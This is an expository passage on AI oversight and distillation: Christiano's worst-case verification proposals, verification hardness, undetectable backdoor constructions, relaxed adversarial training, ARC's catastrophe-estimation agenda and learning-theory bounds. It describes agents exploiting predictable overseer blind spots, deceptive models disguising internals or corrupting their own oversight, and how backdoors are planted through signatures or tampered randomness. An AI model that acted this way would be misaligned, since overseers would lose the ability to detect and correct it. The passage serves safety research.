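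A worst-case proof can stop distillation from adding new misses if the input set in each round includes every question the next overseer might ask. It doesn't address errors in the starting model, which overseers that each ask ten questions could magnify 10,000-fold by the fifth round. One-sided safety can also fail, because a harmless false alarm in one round can lead to a dangerous miss in the next. For example, if a fast judge wrongly rejects the action "close the valve", the next overseer may conclude that the valve should stay open.

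### Keeping the overseer ahead

Christiano thought that worst-case techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model in training. He thought other researchers were pessimistic partly because they imagined the reverse.

In an essay on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, Christiano stated the requirement more exactly. Let A(a) be the overseer's score for action a, V(a) the action's true value, and E the evidence that the agent has. For every action and any evidence, the requirement is

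𝔼[A(a) | E] = 𝔼[V(a) | E].

The overseer may make mistakes, but the agent must not be able to predict them. Suppose the agent knows that a contract's harmful clause is on page 90 and that the overseer reads only the first 50 pages. The agent then expects the contract to score higher than it deserves, and training would reward the agent for proposing the contract.

Christiano thought the requirement was realistic because the overseer can work much harder than the agent. It might spend several hours on a decision that the agent made in a minute, and consult hundreds of times with assistants as capable as the agent. He also argued that an aligned system 10% as efficient as an unaligned one could act as overseer and train an efficient aligned system. This is the same reasoning as in the 2018 proposal, but without a proof connecting the two systems.

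### Doubts and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that training could produce a reliable first model. He expected a network trained on human labels to match them in most cases but to have "weird squiggles", where it departs strangely from the labels on special inputs that look ordinary. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, already showed this problem, and he did not think more computing power would fix it. He also expected that a first model able to build better successors would already have to be very capable, and therefore dangerous. He did not believe that such a complicated recursive scheme would work within the first few attempts.

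Christiano replied that he wanted a model that never fails catastrophically and didn't need an exact copy of human judgement. Such a model can keep a very wide margin around anything irreversible. This works only if the margin doesn't make the task much harder and developers can train for it. He guessed that resisting adversarial examples takes a larger network and more data, but is achievable. Redwood's later experiment offers some support for Yudkowsky, since people could still find failures within half an hour on a deliberately narrow task.

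Another participant objected that a wide margin is hard to define when an AI helps with something as large as preventing a nuclear war. Splitting the work into small decisions protects against scattered errors, but a flaw in the AI's understanding would corrupt many decisions in the same way.

A more technical doubt concerned the step from one round to the next. An overseer that performs well on average might recognise bad behaviour in almost every model except the one it is currently training. Christiano answered that testing the current model would make up about half of the overseer's work, so failing at it would count as poor average performance. Developers could also repeat the test many times. If the overseer failed 10% of the time, 10% of the tests would fail, which is different from the model misbehaving on 10% of its inputs. He agreed that the objection might apply to the chain of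 verified models but wasn't sure how serious it was. A proof in that chain uses the overseer's verdicts directly, so repeating the proof wouldn't correct a wrong verdict.

In a later debate, a critic asked how supervising models could learn to judge plans too complex and dangerous to include in training. Christiano replied by asking why the planning model should generalise to such plans if the supervisors could not. The answer may depend on the subject. A commenter on the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggested that a complex physical object, such as an air conditioner, may be much harder to check than a mathematical proof.

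### How reliable slow judges are now

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested language models on judgements that have no answer key. They had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark is 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher rated one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it in 60% of pairs, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

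Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was the only model whose accuracy rose with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. It improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, which developers can partly correct by averaging the results from both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. A majority vote would probably have lowered its accuracy on those 18 pairs.

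Before discussion, people agreed with researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they were strongly confident in. The discussion was a small example of amplification, and the models had no equivalent. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. A commenter estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web. A slower model judge might therefore do better, but the labels are too uncertain to serve as a specification for a proof.

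Models do much better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of machine-learning experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental compute. Anthropic used this difference in August 2026 when it set AI agents to work on alignment failures for which an objective benchmark could be used to check whether a fix worked. This resembles Christiano's suggestion of starting with a restricted range of questions, but it leaves out questions without such a benchmark, which are the ones that most need an overseer.

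## How costly the check is, and whether it can be avoided

Verifying the fast model may take many more of the slow model's judgements than training it does. In the comments on Christiano's 2018 essay, Rohin Shah doubted that developers could pay for that many.

### The exchange between Shah and Christiano

Shah pointed out that most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, but an overseer's judgement takes a lot of time and effort to get. Developers would somehow have to extrapolate from a limited number of verdicts to every possible input.

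Christiano replied that making the specification faster than the model wouldn't help much. If the slow model takes somewhat more compute to run than the fast one, verification should also take only somewhat more. Shah then restated his worry as a ratio. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and he expected this ratio to grow as the environment became more complex. He was less confident of this when the training data cover everything the environment can do, but training then takes a lot of resources.

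Christiano wasn't convinced this was true in general. Some properties are easy to satisfy, in the sense that a random network has them or any given network has a close neighbour that does. If the model must learn behaviour hard enough to use nearly all its capacity, verifying an easy property might add little to the total resources needed. Shah agreed that his own point didn't always hold and so wasn't a clear obstruction.

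The cost of the check depends on how much more the slow model costs to run than the fast one. Suppose a verifier splits the input set into N boxes and analyses both models on each, at a total cost of N(c_f + c_s), where c_f and c_s are the costs of one pass through the fast and slow models. If the slow model costs twice as much as the fast one, the check costs three times as much as analysing the fast model alone. In the invented budget above, a slow judgement costs $2 and a fast one $0.0002, so the check costs about 10,000 times as much. N may also grow, because a larger slow model has more unstable neurons to split on.

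Shah's objection is much stronger if the verifier can only query the slow model and can't read its weights, because the verifier then needs a separate answer for each input.

Some properties are easy to prove. If a controller's output must never exceed 10, developers can add a final layer that caps the output at 10, and the proof then needs to cover only that layer, however large the network is. Proving that the slow model approves the fast model's output is rarely so simple. The proof would be easier if the slow model approved some fallback action, such as asking a person, on every input. Developers could make any agent safer by having it fall back more often, but they would still have to prove that its other actions were acceptable.

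### Searching every environment

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), which introduced the formal setting above, Christiano proposed that developers "harden" the agent before each real episode by searching every environment and retraining it on each catastrophe they find. This process converges because the agent learns from each correction, and a competent learner can't keep making catastrophic mistakes forever. If T is the time the agent needs to learn the best policy that never causes a catastrophe, the number of corrections is at most T plus the number of real episodes. For example, if T is 50,000 and there are 10,000 real episodes, developers make at most 60,000 corrections.

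But each correction requires searching all the environments again, and each extra yes-or-no observation doubles the number of sequences to try. In the notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, Alek Westover therefore treats hardening as a proof that the problem can be solved in exponential time, and remarks that even a chess agent could face too many states.

If adversarial training replaces the full search, the real episode begins once a set number of the adversary's attempts in a row have found no failure. Christiano illustrated the weakness of this approach in 2018 by supposing that it takes 2^k seconds to find the kth failure. A year's search would then find 24 failures, and a search a thousand times longer would find only ten more. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce some of the failures that the adversary missed.

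### Why verification is hard in general

Verifiers avoid listing every input, but no known method does so efficiently for every network. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives this small example:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₅)

Each variable is true or false, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula is satisfied if every bracket contains something true, which happens for 20 of the 32 possible assignments. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula of this type has any satisfying assignment. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

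A ReLU network can evaluate such a formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and a, b and c are the values of the three terms in a bracket, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. For m brackets, a final neuron can compute ReLU(sum − (m − 1)), where sum is the total of the bracket values. This is 1 if every bracket is true and 0 otherwise. A few more neurons can handle inputs between 0 and 1.

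Proving that this network always outputs 0 means proving that the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. The same holds for comparing two models. If the slow model is this network and the fast model always outputs 0, they agree on every input only if the formula can't be satisfied.

One satisfying assignment is enough to show that the two models disagree, but there may be no short certificate that they agree. If there always were one, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

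All of this concerns the worst case. The best verifiers solve most of the competition's tasks, so many useful questions about small networks are much easier than the worst case.

### Could someone else supply a short proof?

A proof that is hard to find might still take little computation to check. Westover and Nathan Sheffield asked whether someone who had distilled a slow circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) into a fast one could convince a sceptic that their outputs agree. They argued informally that no method can do this with little computation for every circuit.

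To see why, imagine a checker that takes far less time than one run of the slow circuit. It accepts some short proof whenever the fast circuit agrees with the slow one, and it accepts no proof when they differ. Someone who was very lucky at guessing could then evaluate any slow circuit S on any input x:

1. Describe a new slow circuit that ignores its own input and always outputs S(x).
2. Take two trivial fast circuits, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. The new circuit agrees with exactly one of them.
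3. Guess which one it is, guess a short proof, and run the checker.

If the checker accepts, the guesser has found S(x) without running S. The whole circuit is too long for the checker to read in the time allowed, so a short program must generate S, but the method requires nothing else of S. It would therefore work for a very wide range of long computations, and complexity theorists don't believe that lucky guesses can shorten all of them.

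This is a weaker obstacle to Christiano's proposal than it may sound, because the check has to happen only once, before deployment, and so can use much more compute than one run of the slow model. In the invented budget, developers already run the slow model 200,000 times. They can also choose a fast model that suits the verifier, whereas the argument is about a method that works for all circuits. Westover and Sheffield also considered requiring only that catastrophe be very unlikely, but that seemed unworkable to them too.

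Shallow circuits can be checked with little computation. In an interactive proof by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, a powerful prover runs the circuit on one input and then answers randomised questions from a much weaker verifier. If the prover gives a wrong output, the verifier will almost certainly detect an inconsistency. The verifier's work depends mainly on the size of the input and the circuit's depth (its number of layers), and grows very slowly with the number of gates.

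This could help a client who distrusts the company running a slow model. It helps much less when an agent must act at once, because the prover still has to run the slow model for every decision. A model that reasons in a long chain of steps is also a deep circuit, so even the verifier saves less computation.

Westover's *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* proves a more encouraging result. An AI with unlimited computing power offers a person a fast function f, which is supposed to equal a function g that the person can query but not inspect. There is also a randomly chosen input x*, which the person doesn't know. After questioning the AI, the person needs a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The rule must flag x* if f and g differ there, but it may flag at most 1% of inputs if the AI was honest and f equals g.

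Westover shows that a person limited to polynomial time can succeed at this game if f and g belong to a family of functions computable in polynomial time. But the AI has to supply a proof for each input at runtime, and the guarantee covers only an error at a random place. An AI that could choose the place would put the error where it did the most damage.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest trainer can make matters much worse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

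One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The backdoored classifier changes its answer when an input conceals a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original classifier, so they can't detect the backdoor through queries alone. Someone who read the weights, though, might notice the part that checks signatures.

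Another construction hides a backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. The trainer runs a standard algorithm, random Fourier features, and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from a clean one, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

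An honest trainer plants no backdoor, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one to appear by accident. But the theorem still limits what developers can prove about an honestly trained classifier. Suppose an efficient verifier reads only the finished weights and never certifies a backdoored classifier. If it often certified clean ones, its verdicts would distinguish clean classifiers from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So it can certify almost none of the clean classifiers that this training algorithm produces.

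An honest trainer can avoid this by supplying a proof along with the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest proving that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers that the client supplied or that several parties generated together. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the algorithm.

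Other defences are less dependable. Further training by gradient descent can fail to remove backdoors based on signatures. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how much an attacker will change the input.

### Describing a dangerous input without finding it

Relaxed adversarial training avoids some of this difficulty by letting the adversary describe a dangerous input without producing it. Westover's example is a model with a rule to kill everyone if its input satisfies a particular 3-SAT formula. An ordinary adversary would have to solve the formula to trigger the rule. A relaxed adversary can point to the rule, and developers can penalise the model for having it. Even if no input could trigger the rule, penalising it does little harm, because a useful model doesn't need such a rule.

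Christiano wanted descriptions that satisfy two conditions. A model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find one that exposes a bad model. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger doesn't restrict the descriptions, as Christiano did, but weights each one by how likely it is to come true. For a description α, the penalty is roughly

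P(an input in deployment fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given an input that fits α).

For the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the overseer might think there is a 2% chance of such an input and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty would be 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The overseer doesn't need to know the factors to estimate either probability. But to estimate the second one, it has to understand the model's internals well enough to predict behaviour that it can't observe, and a deceptive model might disguise the relevant parts.

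In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the model in training, so a misaligned model might corrupt its own oversight. He suggests using an earlier version that developers still trust. If it finds a problem, it can search back through saved versions for the point where the problem appeared, and developers can retrain from just before then. This works only if the model can't become good enough at deception between checks to fool the earlier version.

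### Estimating the probability of catastrophe

ARC's estimation plan starts from the same imbalance in cost as Christiano's 2018 proposal. Developers can use a catastrophe detector C to train a model M, but running C on all of M's outputs afterwards would be too expensive. By default, C would be a weaker, trusted AI with more time to think. It could question M about its proposed action, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. ARC wants to estimate how often M would trigger C on inputs from some distribution.

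Random sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of very rare catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of an alarm is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this directly, but developers could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

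The result depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If a model tended to make them all true together, the real probability could be as high as 10^−6, a trillion times larger. A useful estimator therefore has to find any structure in the model that connects them. An algorithm would read a formal explanation of that structure. ARC does not expect people to understand the structure, and the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

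Accurate estimation is NP-hard too, so ARC aims for estimates that make good use of the available information. In a 3-SAT formula with three different variables in each bracket, a random assignment satisfies each bracket with probability 7/8. Treating the brackets of the formula above as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^3, or 67%, but the true figure is 62.5%. This method is right on average for randomly chosen formulas, but it could be badly wrong for a formula that a training process had selected because it was easy to satisfy.

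ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer gave a cryptographic reason for this. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient analysis of the finished model could work, but someone who had watched its training might still know what it contained. ARC conjectures that finding an explanation need take no more than a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total time would double.

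The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, when its weights are random. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as means and variances for each layer from those of the layer before, without ever running the network. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), proves that the estimates are good on average over random weights as the network becomes very wide.

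To reach an error of about ε on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε². At width 256 with four hidden layers, ARC's method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did particularly well on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30% with about the computation needed for N samples.

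ARC also tried this on distillation. It estimated the difference between a teacher and a student of different widths directly from their weights, then trained the student to reduce that estimate. The method did not beat ordinary training, but it shows that developers can train a student without running either network on examples. The estimate covers only the student's average error.

Trained networks are much harder, because training creates patterns that these statistics miss. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and outputs 1 if the answers match. The output is always 1, but an estimator that models one layer at a time may treat the two answers as unrelated coin flips and estimate an average of 0.5. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals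 beat naive sampling in language-model experiments. But as of 2024, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause trouble.

Winer acknowledged in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He said that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also needs a precise definition of good behaviour to train towards. Winer wrote that this definition could be a slow, impractical function, much like Christiano's slow model, and considered it the most neglected part of the agenda. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further worry that an explanation of why a model performs well in training may leave out its scheming, because the scheming contributes nothing to that performance.

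Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

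## What learning theory guarantees about a distilled model

Developers who can't verify a fast model can still compare it with the slow model on a random sample of cases. Learning theory describes how much they can conclude from that comparison.

### Testing on random cases

Suppose the fast model disagrees with the slow one on a fraction p of cases. The probability that n random comparisons show no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3/n, this probability is about e^−3, or 5%. So after n comparisons without a disagreement, developers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. Unlike Hubinger's formula for a clean training record, this bound doesn't depend on which rates seemed likely beforehand.

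The test cases must be new to the fast model. Reusing them to choose between models also weakens the result, because a bad model may pass by luck. If developers test 1,000 versions on the same sample and deploy one that passes, the limit rises from 3/n to about 10/n.

The table applies the rule to a system that makes a billion decisions, which takes 20 days in the invented budget above.

| Comparisons, all in agreement | Limit on the disagreement rate | Expected disagreements in a billion decisions | Cost of the test at $2 each |
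|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 15 in a million | up to 15,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | up to 1,000 | $6 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | up to 1 | $6 billion |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | up to 0.01 | $600 billion |

A spam filter that made 15,000 errors in a billion decisions would be excellent, but if a single error is a catastrophe, only the last row offers much protection, and it still allows a 1% chance of an error in those 20 days.

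Many disagreements are harmless false alarms, but random testing is especially poor at finding misses. If one output in 10,000 is unacceptable, a random sample of 200,000 contains only about 20 unacceptable outputs. A fast judge that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of unacceptable outputs, or about 14,000 in a billion decisions. Developers can deliberately collect more unacceptable outputs, but the result then applies only to outputs like those.

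### When the inputs change

The rule of three also assumes that the system will face the same mix of cases in use as in the test. Suppose a fast judge of software changes is wrong about every change written in one obscure programming language, and such changes make up one case in a million. A test with 200,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of including none of them. At 50 million decisions a day, the judge makes about 50 of these errors daily. If a new customer raises the language's share to 5%, the judge makes 2.5 million of them daily.

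If no set of inputs becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can't rise by more than a factor of w. In the example, w is 50,000. Developers rarely know w in advance, and there is no limit if the system encounters inputs that could never have appeared in the test. An attacker who finds one bad input can also submit it repeatedly. A worst-case certificate avoids all these problems as long as the inputs stay within the verified set.

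### PAC-distillation

The rule of three applies to a finished student. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies how much data and computing time it takes to produce a good student. The theory adapts a standard definition of learning, PAC ("probably approximately correct").

In PAC-distillation, an algorithm receives the teacher f, including its weights, and n inputs drawn at random from an unknown distribution D. It must choose a student g from a fixed class, such as all networks of a certain size. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

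P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for an input x drawn from D.

In PAC-learning, the algorithm receives only sampled inputs and their correct labels. Distillation is never harder than PAC-learning, because anyone who has the teacher can use it to label the inputs and then run a PAC-learning algorithm. It can be much easier, because the teacher's weights also determine its answers to inputs outside the sample. The only information a distillation algorithm lacks is how common each input is.

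Boix-Adserà calls distillation perfect if the student class can match the teacher to any desired accuracy. In that case, about log(1/δ)/ε sampled inputs are enough to keep the student's error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this is about 3/ε (the rule of three), so for an error rate of one in a million, about three million inputs are enough, however large the teacher is. When a model learns from labels instead, the number usually grows with the complexity of the model class.

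The proof lists all possible inputs in a fixed order. For any m, some student agrees with the teacher on the first m inputs. The algorithm draws a sample of n inputs, finds the one furthest down the list, and chooses a student that agrees with the teacher up to that point. This student can be wrong only on later inputs. If these later inputs had a total probability above ε, the whole sample would miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than δ.

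The theorem covers the number of sampled inputs but not the computing time. To find a student that agrees with the teacher on the first m inputs, the algorithm may have to run the teacher on all of them, which is impractical when the teacher is slow. No algorithm can manage with far fewer samples in every case. Boix-Adserà gives an example where one input is very common and another has probability ε. Unless the rare input turns up in the sample, the algorithm can't determine that the student needs to get it right, even with complete knowledge of the teacher.

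If the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for texts up to a fixed length, perfect distillation also requires the student class to contain, for every teacher, a student that gives the same output on every input. Small networks rarely meet this condition, so developers have to look for the best imperfect student, which can take far more data.

Suppose the inputs come in pairs and every available student gets exactly one input in each pair wrong. The best student is wrong about the rarer input in each pair, so the algorithm has to learn which input is rarer in every pair. With a million possible inputs, it needs at least 250,000 samples to come within one percentage point of the best student with 99% confidence. Under perfect distillation, 461 samples would bring the error rate itself below 1%.

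The best student by this measure may be a bad choice for safety, because it makes its mistakes on rare inputs, which may be the dangerous ones. Developers could give dangerous mistakes more weight, but would first need the slow model to identify those mistakes.

### Teachers with a simple structure

Distillation works much better when the teacher computes something simple. Boix-Adserà considers a network whose answer depends on only k of its d yes-or-no inputs. Learning such a function from noisy examples probably takes at least d^k operations, or 10^15 if k is 5 and d is 1,000. Someone who can run the network on inputs of their choice can recover the function with perhaps a few hundred runs. The copy is then almost certain to be exact on every input, so the result holds for any distribution of inputs.

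A similar result applies to decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. A tree for judging software changes might ask whether a change affects the login code and, if so, whether a test covers the change. If a network has learned to behave exactly like some unknown small tree, recovering that tree from the network's answers alone is NP-hard.

Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by also using the activity of the network's neurons. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which here means that each path down the tree has a matching weighted sum of neurons. For example, one sum would equal 1 when a change affects the login code and has no test, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm checks which short paths have such a sum, extends those that do, and assembles a tree from the results. It runs in polynomial time if all inputs are equally likely, but for other distributions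 the time can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

The algorithm recovered randomly generated decision trees from networks that had learned them, checking only a tiny fraction of the possible paths. A small tree would make a good fast model because developers could verify it branch by branch. But Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees are almost certainly too simple to replace a large language model, so distilling into a tree is unlikely to work when the slow model is built from a language model.

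### A bound on the student's generalisation

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, compare how well the teacher and student carry over from training to new data. The teacher's generalisation gap is its average loss on new data minus its average loss in training. The student's gap is its loss on new data, measured against the correct labels, minus its loss in training, measured against the teacher's labels. They prove that

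student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + σ√(2K).

Here σ describes how much the teacher's gap varies from one training run to another. K measures how much the student's training process differs from the teacher's, including any difference between the teacher's labels and the real ones. If the teacher's gap is 0.02, σ is 0.01 and K is 2, the student's gap is at most 0.04.

More data usually makes σ smaller. But in a worked example by Li and He, where the student is too small to reproduce its teacher, K grows in proportion to the amount of data. The two effects cancel out, leaving a penalty that no amount of data removes. The bound also guarantees nothing if the student's training can produce a model that the teacher's training never could, because K is then infinite.

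This result is weaker than a limit on disagreements, because a student that does equally badly in training and on new data also has a small gap. The gap is also an average over inputs and training runs, so it is almost no evidence of how the student will behave on one rare, dangerous input.

### How an agent's errors build up

A fast agent's actions, including its mistakes, affect its later inputs. For example, a driving model might learn from recordings of an expert who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the model drifts towards the edge, its input is a view of the road that never appeared in the recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

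In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage this can do. Suppose a student makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations its teacher encounters, and acts for T steps, each with a loss of at most 1. The student's expected total loss then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε, as *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) restates their result.

The bound grows with T² because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may cause losses at every later step. With a mistake rate of one in 100,000 over 1,000 steps, the expected extra loss would be 0.01 if the student recovered at once and about 5 if it never recovered, compared with the bound of 10.

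DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains the student to recover from its mistakes. The student acts for a while, and developers record the situations it gets into. They ask the teacher what it would have done in each one, add the answers to the training data, train the student again and repeat. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra loss then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the teacher can recover from any single mistake with limited extra loss. In the paper's experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game with a human teacher and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the teacher.

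Plain imitation may not be as bad as the T² bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses plain imitation and DAgger using logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a student for giving the teacher's action a low probability. It finds a smaller difference between them than researchers had thought.

Language models have the same problem, since each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the most common way to distil them is still to train the student on text the teacher wrote. In the newer alternative, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

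The teacher's scores may be unreliable in situations it would never reach on its own. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple navigation task in which the teacher and the untrained student head for different targets. The teacher's feedback is accurate near its own route and becomes noisier further from it.

But the teacher may still perform well there. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) looked at situations late in a task where an untrained student and its teacher disagreed most. When the teacher took over from those points, it did better than the student in every environment. A slow model might therefore give more useful guidance by taking over for a while than by scoring each of the student's steps.

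All of these methods let the student make mistakes during training. Those mistakes are harmless in a game or a good simulator, and Christiano's batch setting assumes they do no harm. If no simulator is realistic enough, the student has to train in a setting where its mistakes have real consequences.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent in this position. At each of T steps, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The mentor could be a person or a slow model.

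Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action y on input x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these values. Even an agent with a 99.9999% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a million steps.

The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Most work on learning of this kind requires only that the average regret per step approach zero, which allows any number of catastrophes as long as they become rare. The agent never observes μ, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

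If the mentor is also likely to fail eventually, both probabilities are close to zero and so is their difference. In the conference version of the work, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) avoid this problem by using the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the mentor has a 1% chance of lasting to the end and the agent has a 0.1% chance, the ordinary regret is 0.009, but the logarithmic regret is 2.3.

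### Learning from similar cases

The agent can't ask about everything, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In other words, using the mentor's action for a similar case adds only a little risk, and the risk is smaller the closer the cases are. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The distance has to reflect what matters. If the risk rises sharply at 3 mm, those two spots shouldn't count as close.

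This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption. Asking about one section gives the agent no information about any other.

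Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. Each wrong action has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But at least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the agent can only guess in those. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−11, or less than one in 50,000.

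### An algorithm that asks less and less

The impossible case requires a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with limited complexity. One such limit is a finite VC dimension, which caps the number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. With this limit, the guarantee also requires the inputs to be spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them in a tiny region. With a stricter limit, finite Littlestone dimension, the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every input.

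The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies with a weight for each, and does the following at every step:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the input and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and sees which action it recommends.
3. It finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor gave that action.
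4. If that input is within a distance r, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the risk from each mistake to L × r. Suppose each input is described by a single number, L is 1, and the agent runs for a billion steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, r is one in a million and the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes, which together add about 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe. The agent asks for help about 32 million times, mostly because of the random checks in step 1.

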